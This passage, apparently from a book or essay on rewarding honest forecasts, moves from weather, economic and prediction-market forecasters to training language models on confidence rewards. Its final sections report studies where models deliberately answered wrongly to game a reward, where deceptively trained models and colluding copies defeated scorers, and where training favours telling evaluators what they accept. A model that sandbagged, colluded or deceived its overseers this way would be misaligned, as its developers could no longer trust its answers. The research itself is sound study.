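A principal needs to treat the forecasts and the reported outcomes separately. The score rewarded a false forecast, but most participants gave a plausible one because of a motive the scoring rule doesn't include. Hao and Houser infer that forecasts may be usable even when participants can't be trusted to report the outcomes accurately. That inference depends on the price of looking honest. Their participants were willing to pay about $6, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have paid $6,000.

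## Observation of working forecasters and markets

Working forecasters often have far more than $6 at stake in a forecast. Their audiences, employers and clients may prefer one forecast to another. But few of them earn money from a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes such payments as rare outside laboratories. Organisations more often use scores to grade or rank people, so forecasters who misreport are usually penalised only indirectly, and perhaps hardly at all. Working forecasters also form their own beliefs, so an observer who sees the report and the outcome still has to guess at the belief.

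### Rain forecasts and the people who hear them

The US National Weather Service began adding probabilities to its public rain forecasts in 1965, which gave researchers a long record to check. They usually check *calibration*. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the occasions when they say 0.3, 40 percent of the occasions when they say 0.4, and so on. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. The forecasters in Brier's much smaller series from 1950 had done far worse.

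A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little, for example by giving a 0.2 chance of rain every day in a town where it rains one day in five. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later paper by Murphy and Winkler, therefore measures qualities besides calibration, such as how much the forecasts given before wet days differ from those given before dry days.

Calibration doesn't prove honesty. Suppose one forecaster reports a 0.7 chance of rain whenever she believes 0.6, to sound decisive, and another reports 0.7 whenever he believes 0.8, to sound careful. If their beliefs are accurate and the two situations come up equally often, it will rain after 70 percent of their combined 0.7 forecasts in the long run, although each one misstated the forecaster's belief.

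In 1972 Murphy and Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to National Weather Service forecasters and got 689 back. About half of the forecasters said that their impressions of how the public interpreted rain probabilities affected them (Murphy and Winkler, 1974, *Probability Forecasts*). Those impressions led some to shade their forecasts towards certainty and others towards the usual frequency of rain. This evidence is valuable because only the forecasters could compare their reports with their beliefs, but it depends on their candour and self-knowledge.

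The best-known accusation against weather forecasters is that some exaggerate the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested this by copying forecasts for 42 places from the broadcaster's website every day for 14 months. They compared the 169,163 forecasts with hourly records from nearby weather stations. Near-term forecasts of a 40 to 90 percent chance of rain were well calibrated, but when the same-day forecast was 20 percent, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. Day-ahead forecasts from April to September averaged 26.2 percent, while rain fell on 19.8 percent of those occasions.

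If *p* is how often it actually rains after a given forecast, the error that Bickel and Kim measured has two parts:

*r* − *p* = (*r* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)

The first part is misreporting and the second is mistaken belief. Outcome data show only their sum, which is 0.2 − 0.055 = 0.145 for the same-day forecasts. The forecasters may have believed 0.2, believed 0.055 and inflated it, or believed something in between and inflated it less.

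Olson (2014), in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, gives the usual explanation for inflated chances of rain, that people notice when a forecaster rules out rain and it rains anyway. A forecaster who worries about this has an outside motive to overstate small chances, and the quadratic score would do little to stop it. A forecaster who says 0.2 while believing 0.055 loses 0.145² of a point on average, or $2.10 under the news channel's $100 payment. The Daily Omnivore's blog post *wet bias* (2014) describes the practice as deliberate and says that The Weather Channel has admitted to it. It also says that local stations exaggerate more, and that some present a 70 percent chance as a certainty.

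Bickel and Kim suggest that the errors may not have been deliberate. The broadcaster's meteorologists changed the probabilities only indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to match. The program counted anything up to 29 percent as dry and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent, so a meteorologist could have published a 20 percent chance of rain without ever having had that number in mind. This explanation fits the data well, since the errors were concentrated at low probabilities, but so does the possibility that meteorologists feared complaints about unexpected rain.

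In a larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) analysed 12.8 million forecasts from 734 weather stations between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts for the warm months gave an average 22.5 percent chance of rain, and it rained on 21.8 percent of occasions, so most of the earlier exaggeration had gone. However, the study left out same-day forecasts, where the worst errors had been. The National Weather Service understated the chance of rain. Its three-day forecasts for the warm months averaged 15.8 percent, but it rained 21.9 percent of the time.

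That gap needn't reflect anyone's beliefs or motives. The National Weather Service's website didn't display chances of 0 and usually didn't display chances of 10 percent, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0. They also found that most of the Service's stated probabilities failed a statistical test of calibration, but with this much data even small errors are enough to fail. For example, 20,000 forecasts of 0.5 would fail if rain fell 51 percent of the time.

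According to Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 0.5 because it thought users would take 0.5 to mean that it didn't know. Among the 16,815 eight-day forecasts in the earlier study, 4,082 were 0.6 and only 95 were 0.5. Some forecasters in the 1972 survey also misstated probabilities because of how they expected people to read them. The Weather Channel may well have been trying to inform its audience, but the policy made its forecasts less accurate. It rains only about a fifth of the time at these stations, so a genuine 0.5 would have been a strong warning. Even this isn't quite a case of an expert hiding a belief, because a computer produced the numbers under a policy that people had chosen, and humans rarely adjusted forecasts so far ahead.

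### Economists who want attention

Economic forecasters publish under their own names and can see their competitors' forecasts. The average of these forecasts, known as the consensus, is public and more accurate than almost any individual's, so an economist who wanted only to be accurate could copy it. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) ask why so many forecasters depart from it.

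Forecasters can gain publicity by being the most accurate in a survey. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, which collects dozens of forecasts each month, holds an annual dinner in honour of the previous year's most accurate forecaster. Business newspapers and magazines profile the winners of their own surveys and seldom mention the losers. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice come top in *Blue Chip*.

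In the model, an employer pays a forecaster for both accuracy and publicity, and measures accuracy by squared error. Forecasters who name the correct figure split the publicity equally. Suppose ten forecasters all agree that growth will be 2 percent with probability 0.5, 1 percent with probability 0.3 and 3 percent with probability 0.2, and that they care only about publicity worth $100,000. If all ten say 2 percent, each has a 0.5 chance of winning a tenth of the prize, for an expected $5,000. A forecaster who alone switches to 1 percent has a 0.3 chance of winning the whole prize, for an expected $30,000. The switching stops when five say 2 percent, three say 1 percent and two say 3 percent, because each then expects $10,000 and nobody can gain by switching.

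Half of the ten forecasters are now predicting a figure that they consider less likely than another. A newspaper reader would think they disagree about the economy, when they all agree. The ten forecasts still average 1.9 percent, which is what each forecaster expects on average, and this would help explain why the consensus is so accurate. If employers paid only for accuracy, all ten would say 1.9 percent.

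Nobody can observe whether real forecasters privately agree, so Laster and colleagues tested a different prediction, that those who gain most from publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. They sorted 20 years of *Blue Chip* growth forecasts by the forecaster's type of employer. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, strayed furthest. Economists at banks and industrial companies, whose employers might be expected to prioritize accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus.

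The pattern fits the publicity motive, but the economists chose their employers, and those with unusual views about the economy may prefer to work for themselves. Economists who sincerely trust their own models over everyone else's will also stray from the consensus. Later research on professional forecasts, including the *Blue Chip* ones, has looked for psychological causes such as over-reaction to news, which can lead economists to publish extreme forecasts that they believe.

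Other studies that Laster and colleagues review have the same difficulty. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts were biased towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called this "wishful expectations" and left open whether it was deliberate. Owen Lamont found in 1996 that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they gained experience. This could be because an established reputation made it safer to stand out, or because experience made them more confident. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested the idea that forecasters of Treasury bill rates adjust their predictions to look competent, but the data didn't support their models.

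### Contests in which only the winner gains

*Blue Chip*'s dinner is in effect a contest with one prize, and contests are a common way to reward forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, gave the top 2 percent of its participants the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Organisers usually score every forecast with a proper rule and reward the highest total. A forecaster's reward then depends on whether anyone else scores higher, so the rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting maximises the expected reward.

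Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict a single event and the one with the higher score wins a prize. The first believes the chance is 0.8 and expects the other to say 0.9. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a probability of 0.2. Reporting 0.95 instead lowers their expected quadratic score by 0.0225, but they then win whenever the event happens, which by their estimate raises their chance of the prize to 0.8.

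Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, told the contest's host, Kaggle, that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. His interview is unusually good evidence of strategic reporting because he explained the strategy himself. An observer who saw only his forecasts might have concluded that he was overconfident.

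Changing the scoring formula can't fix this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance gives every entrant a strict incentive to be honest. Once the other entries are fixed, a report matters to the entrant only because it determines the outcomes in which they win. A finite number of yes-or-no events allows only finitely many sets of winning outcomes, but there are infinitely many possible reports. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same outcomes, and an entrant who believes one of them has no reason to prefer it to the others.

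Their repair is to hold a lottery and let the scores determine the odds. With *n* entrants and a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, an entrant wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) · (own score − average score of the others)

These probabilities always add up to 1. An entrant can't affect the other entrants' scores, so the best way to raise this probability is to raise their own expected score, which means reporting honestly. (Hudson's method of paying two experts against each other depends on the same subtraction.) As under the binarized rule, attitudes to risk don't matter. For the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival who says 0.9, the two contests compare as follows:

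| Report | Chance of winning if the top score takes the prize | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

The drawback, also visible in the table, is that the lottery favours accuracy so slightly that the prize goes almost at random. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2 percent chance of winning. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can favour accuracy more strongly in every case.

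When there are many events, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as entrants think that learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others. But the number of events needed can be very large. Suppose the true chance is always 0.8, one entrant always says 0.8 and the other always says 0.9. The better forecaster wins each lottery with probability 0.505, and would need about 27,000 events to have a 95 percent chance of the prize. If the prize went to the higher total score and both entrants' reports stayed the same, about 170 events would be enough. An organiser who wants to find the best forecaster quickly therefore has a reason to tolerate some exaggeration.

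Exaggeration may even help someone who only wants the average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. When forecasters hold different evidence, the average of their honest forecasts tends not to be extreme enough, and exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts already correct the problem and benefit from honest reports.

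### Markets and the events they are about

Prediction markets come closer than contests to paying for accuracy. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 expects to profit by buying below 60 cents and to lose money by pushing the price above that. As with a scoring rule, however, a trader may also have something to gain outside the market.

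Economists who studied trading records from the exchange Intrade found that a single trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks of the 2012 US presidential election. The trader lost several million dollars. The purchases kept Romney's price higher on Intrade than on other exchanges, and someone who wanted the race to look close might have thought that worth the money. But a trader who expected Romney to win, or who wanted insurance against that result, could have made the same purchases.

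Changing an event can be cheaper than moving its market price, especially when one person decides the event. Many contracts now depend on whether a public figure will say a particular word. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, told listeners at the end of an earnings call that he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out a list of words people had bet on, including "blockchain" and "Web3". He did this openly and seemed to treat it as a joke, but he settled the bets in a few seconds. Any trader who had known his plan would have made money from an accurate forecast, like the employee in Shi and colleagues' example who sabotages a product and correctly predicts the delay.

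The most prominent cases of 2026 concern inside information. ABC News, in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), describes worry about bets by people connected to the event they are betting on. Prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by buying contracts on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*. If the soldier held $1 contracts until they paid out, those figures imply an average price of about 8 cents, so other traders thought the capture unlikely.

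If the charge is true, the market's incentive for honest reporting worked. Someone who knew more than the other traders bet on that knowledge, and the purchases would have moved the price towards the truth. But such bets can do harm that a scoring rule does not measure. A rising price can warn the target of a secret operation, and people who know about the operation may be able to change its timing to suit a bet.

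Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department by August 2026. By October, it had also investigated dozens of election-related cases (KSMU, *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026). Masnick (2026), citing *Wall Street Journal* reporting, writes that influencers hired by the company faked winning bets in their videos. In one video, a student appears to win $100,000 because President Trump said "McDonald's" in public.

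Referrals and investigations include only the trades that someone noticed, and they do not establish guilt. A large, well-timed purchase might come from an insider, a manipulator or a lucky gambler. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence from outside the market, such as messages, job records or a confession.

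## Experiments with trained language models

The developer of a language model has more control than the principals in earlier sections. The developer picks the questions, sets the score, keeps every answer and can ask the model the same question thousands of times. The score also works differently from the news channel's payment, which gave a meteorologist who already wanted money a reason to report a belief they already held. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't have to want the score or even have any information about it. Over many rounds, the scores help shape the model's behaviour, including any aims it develops.

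Expected-score calculations still apply, because they identify the behaviour with the highest average score, which is the behaviour training pushes the model towards. But training may not get the model all the way there. An expert under contract is also paid by score for every report, whereas a model in everyday use usually receives no score, so any honesty it shows has to be a habit left over from training.

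Training a language model to predict the next word with the logarithmic score gives it good probabilities for words. But this training treats a statement such as "I'm 90 percent sure" as more text to predict, and doesn't compare it with how often the model is right. Researchers who want such statements to be reliable have to score them separately. They usually judge the result by comparing stated confidence with the share of correct answers. As with the rain forecasters, this measures calibration, not honesty.

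### Rewarding accurate confidence

The standard reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess that turns out to be right earns as much as a careful answer, and a confident error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state the probability *r* that its answer was correct, and used the reward

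*x* − (*x* − *r*)²

where *x* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

The reward expands to 2*r* − *r*² for a correct answer and −*r*² for a wrong one, which is the lopsided rule that Chen and Kash derived for paying an adviser. Like the adviser, the model both chooses an answer and forecasts whether it will be correct. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p*². An answer with a 0.9 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.81, and one with a 0.3 chance has 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state is always the answer's actual chance of being correct, and that the best answer to give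 is the one most likely to be correct.

The reward needs the correctness term because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct and the model reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.21 when *p* is 0.3 and zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and it produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

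At low confidence, the penalty is larger for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so the bonus for correctness also has to be large enough to cover the difference. For the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − *r*)² − *r*² = 1 − 2*r*, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − *r*)/*r*), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.01 and grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. No finite bonus can cover it at every confidence level, so the proof requires a bounded score.

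In a small experiment, the logarithmic version of the reward taught a model to avoid guessing. The task was to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities after seeing up to five draws. The model could also give an invalid answer, which was always wrong. Under the logarithmic version, an honest guess with a 0.34 chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.30, while an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of zero. The model trained on this version soon gave the invalid answer almost every time. The model trained on the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4 percent of the time.

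The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions were missing one paragraph and another third were missing both, so the model could often do little more than guess. To measure calibration, Damani and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a result of 0 means perfect calibration.

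| Training reward | Correct, same kind of question | Calibration error | Correct, six other kinds of question | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
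| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence above 0.9 for nearly everything. Adding the Brier penalty removed most of this miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The logarithmic penalty did slightly worse than the Brier penalty, but unlike in the small experiment, it didn't make the model collapse into deliberate errors.

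A model could achieve a low calibration error by stating 0.62 every time, like a forecaster who gives the town's average chance of rain every day. This model did somewhat better than that. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher stated confidence about 69 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 percent for the model trained only for correctness.

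Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the instructions did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. Its error on unfamiliar questions was still large, however, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be correct.

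Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated this training on mathematics problems with three models and got a less favourable result. Calibration again improved over correctness-only training, but the models' accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points. In theory the Brier penalty does not reduce accuracy at the optimum, so accuracy presumably fell because training hadn't reached the optimum. On other kinds of question the models remained overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.28.

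Lee and Lee propose asking the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. They add a penalty on the gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and on confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. This lowered the calibration error for all three models and recovered part of the lost accuracy. But their reward isn't proper, because if both added penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct maximises its expected reward by stating 0.4. The improvement may come partly from that bias, since trained models tend to be overconfident and a reward that favours understatement will bring their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

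### Honest confidence in a deliberately wrong answer

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several of the many other mixtures of bonus and penalty that look just as reasonable. Some of them taught the small models in the study to answer wrongly on purpose.

One mixture kept the bonus at 1 and doubled the Brier penalty. The best confidence to state is still the true chance of being correct, so the reward is strictly proper for the stated confidence. But an honest answer with a chance *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is −0.12 when *p* is 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns zero, so it has a higher expected reward than an honest answer whenever *p* is below one half. With the logarithmic penalty at full weight, the threshold is about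 0.65.

These rewards lack a property that Tan and colleagues call *Best Effort*. Under a reward with this property, a model that states its confidence honestly always earns more on average for an answer that is more likely to be correct. The original mixture has the property because its expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance of being correct, and this always rises with *p*. Under the doubled penalty, the expected reward first falls, reaching −0.125 when *p* is one quarter. A simple test for the property is whether a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The doubled penalty fails because, at a stated confidence of 0, a correct answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. This penalty is bounded, so boundedness isn't enough unless the bonus is also large enough to match.

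The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, after training with four of the rewards. The reading questions again had some paragraphs missing.

| Training reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | DeepMath problems, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
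| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy reading questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because giving up raises the expected score only where the model is likely to fail. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

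Such a report is honest, because the model says its answer has no chance of being correct, and that is true. Like the employee who forecasts a delay after secretly causing it, the model makes its own forecast come true. Strict propriety ensures that honest forecasts score best in expectation, but it doesn't ensure that the model tries to answer correctly. A developer might not notice the problem because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy could keep rising while the model gives up on some of the questions.

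The models didn't exploit every reward that could be exploited. On another set of mathematics problems, and on reading questions with all the paragraphs present, the doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged. A logarithmic penalty at about a fifth of full weight also did no visible harm. That penalty fails the test only at confidences below one in 203, where a model has little to gain. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when models exploit a reward. Passing the test also didn't guarantee good results, since one reward that passed still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1 percent.

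Tan and colleagues built a range of strictly proper rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence and some of which do the reverse. In theory, the best confidence to state under any of them is the true chance of being correct. In practice, models trained with lighter penalties for overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. At that end of the range, the rewards approach the plain reward for correctness, under which stated confidence makes no difference. Palfrey and Wang's human participants likewise gave different reports under two strictly proper rules. The shape and size of the penalty therefore matter for a learner that hasn't reached the optimum.

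### Questions whose answers nobody can mark

All these rewards depend on someone marking the answers. Developers also want honest answers to questions that nobody can mark, such as whether a long and difficult argument is sound. Survey designers have a similar problem. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, give the example of asking people whether they would buy a new product, when the designer cannot verify their answers.

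*Peer prediction* methods score an answer by comparing it with what other participants say. An early version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) required the planner to know in advance how likely each combination of answers was. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) had already avoided this requirement by asking respondents to predict everyone else's answers as well as give their own. Cvitanić and colleagues show that a planner who doesn't know those probabilities needs the second question, because asking for answers alone can't make honesty an equilibrium.

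Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the missing probabilities from a separate language model, here called the scorer. The scorer predicts one participant's answer twice, once without help and once after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as the hint receives

ln(probability with the hint) − ln(probability without it)

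This is the improvement in the scorer's logarithmic score, so an answer earns more if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

Suppose two geologists each examine a rock sample from a site that nobody will drill. Each sample looks rich or poor with equal probability, and the two samples match 80 percent of the time. Before hearing the first geologist's report, the scorer gives a probability of 0.5 that the second will say "rich". After hearing the first say "rich", it gives 0.8. If the second also says "rich", the first gets a score of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the second says "poor", the first gets a score of −0.92.

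A first geologist who has seen a rich sample, and expects the second to be honest, has these choices:

| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| "Rich" (honest) | 0.19 |
| Nothing informative | 0 |
| "Poor" (a lie) | −0.64 |

The calculation depends on what the second geologist does. If the second geologist secretly reports the opposite of what they saw, the first geologist's two figures swap, so lying earns 0.19. If both geologists reverse their answers and the scorer has learned to expect this, they each earn exactly what they would have earned by answering honestly. Cvitanić and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the Bayesian Truth Serum, where the strict equilibria are honest reporting and versions of it with the labels switched.

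Peer prediction therefore offers a weaker guarantee than a strictly proper rule, which favours honesty whatever anyone else does. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that the participants and the scorer share a *prior*, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. If a geologist thought the two samples usually differed, but the scorer thought they usually matched, the geologist could expect to score higher by lying.

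Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants whose priors differ. If there are enough participants and scorers, all drawn from one population whose disagreements are bounded, no participant can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying. Both theorems cover only a participant who lies alone, not a group that agrees on the same lie.

### Training away deception with a small scorer

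To test the method, Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions with known answers, but withheld the answers from training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to repair the model with peer prediction.

Four copies of the original Llama model answered each question, one of them with instructions to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM-135M, had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Its prompt contained a few earlier questions with answers from two students called Alice and Bob, followed by a new question with Alice's answer. A program calculated the probability the scorer gave to Bob's answer, then repeated the calculation without Alice's answers. Alice's score was the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then trained the damaged model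 on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The model regained most of its lost accuracy with a scorer about one-sixtieth its size. Asking a judge model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The scorer only has to use one answer to help predict another, whereas a judge has to recognise a good answer, and a larger model's output can mislead it into accepting a bad one.

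In tests that scored answers without any training, weak scorers often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A juror who can work out the truth alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the testimony, so the witness's honesty makes a much bigger difference.

The results varied by scorer and by subject, however. When Qwen2.5-7B supplied both an honest and a deceptive answer, a scorer with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest answer the higher score on 78.5 percent of questions. A scorer with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44.3 percent, which is worse than chance, and one with 7 billion did so on 74.1 percent. Across topics within mathematics, average scores rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), but in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56. A developer would therefore need some questions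 with known answers to check whether a scorer worked on a given subject.

Collusion was a problem in practice as well as in theory. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and four participants, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller scorer resisted collusion better. With it, a participant that switched from honesty to deception while the others did not change generally scored worse, even if most of the others were deceptive. In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instructions to deceive, which gave honest answers an initial advantage.

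The deceptive models in that experiment gave false answers because Qiu and colleagues had instructed or trained them to. The instructions asked for false but extremely convincing answers. A model following them gains nothing from being believed and doesn't change its approach when a lie scores badly. Reversing a recent round of training may also be much easier than changing a model that deceives for a purpose of its own. Such a model might figure out how the scoring works, settle on the same falsehoods as its copies, or answer honestly only until training ends.

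Qiu and colleagues partly address this with a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without anyone asking it to. Weaker scorers were again better at telling its answers from those of an honest model. But the researchers only scored the model's answers and didn't try to train it to stop misleading people. Whether peer prediction can make a model with a motive to deceive answer honestly remains untested.

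### Honest answers and answers that an evaluator would accept

Even if every answer could be marked perfectly, a developer using peer prediction would still be uncertain about what a model had learned, so the lack of known right answers is not the only difficulty. Friedl and colleagues consider a weather-reporting system that could answer honestly or tell evaluators what they would accept, and they derive two separate results from this problem.

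Suppose an engineer marks a model's verdicts on whether computer programs work, and always overlooks one subtle kind of bug. One model gives its own best guess about each program. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, gives the verdict that the engineer would reach. If 5 percent of the training programs contain the bug and both models understand programs perfectly, the honest model gets credit for 95 percent of its verdicts and the simulator for all of them, so training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. They prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator.

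The developers might notice the engineer's weakness and remove those programs from the training set. All the marks are then correct, and both models get full credit. But the models still give different verdicts when a user later asks about a program with the bug. The second theorem covers this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable model over the other may produce either.

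In the second theorem, the risk of dishonest answers lies outside training. But for questions that the evaluator marks correctly, Friedl and colleagues conclude that rewarding truth also rewards honesty if the model is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, because its honest answers are then exactly the true ones.

The proofs make several simplifying assumptions:

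- The developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The model is never mistaken about what it observes directly.
- For the theorem about learnable mistakes, the model's answers affect nothing except its reward.

The second theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between two models that behave alike. Real training methods probably aren't, since they may reach some solutions more easily than others. Training might tend to produce honest models if stating a belief takes less computation than predicting an engineer's opinion of it, or simulators if the engineer's opinions are easier to learn than the facts. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't give the probability of either result.

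Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one that scoring rules solve. Someone who designs a payment takes the participant's aims as fixed and makes honesty serve them. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to state what the object is worth to them, but the seller has to hand over the object each time. A developer instead wants training to shape the model's aims so that it answers honestly later, when honesty is no longer rewarded.

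They also point out that a scoring rule takes a full set of probabilities, whereas their model asserts only the answer it rates most likely. This difference probably matters less, because a simulator could also learn to state probabilities. It would report the chance that the evaluator will accept an answer, and would get the highest possible expected score under a strictly proper rule.

Something similar but harmless happens in Damani and colleagues' experiment. A program marked the reading answers by whether they exactly matched a stored text. A model that was sure of its answer but expected its wording to differ from the stored text would have earned the most by stating low confidence. The reward trains the model to report its confidence that the answer will match, which is a good substitute for its confidence that the answer is correct only when the marking is reliable. Peer prediction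 has a similar ambiguity, since an honest answer and one chosen to predict the other participants earn the same score when the two answers coincide.

The theorem doesn't apply to training that uses more than a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computations for signs of what it believes. They also suggest testing these methods on models in which researchers have planted hidden knowledge. The researchers would then know the honest answer in advance, as in laboratory experiments with induced beliefs.
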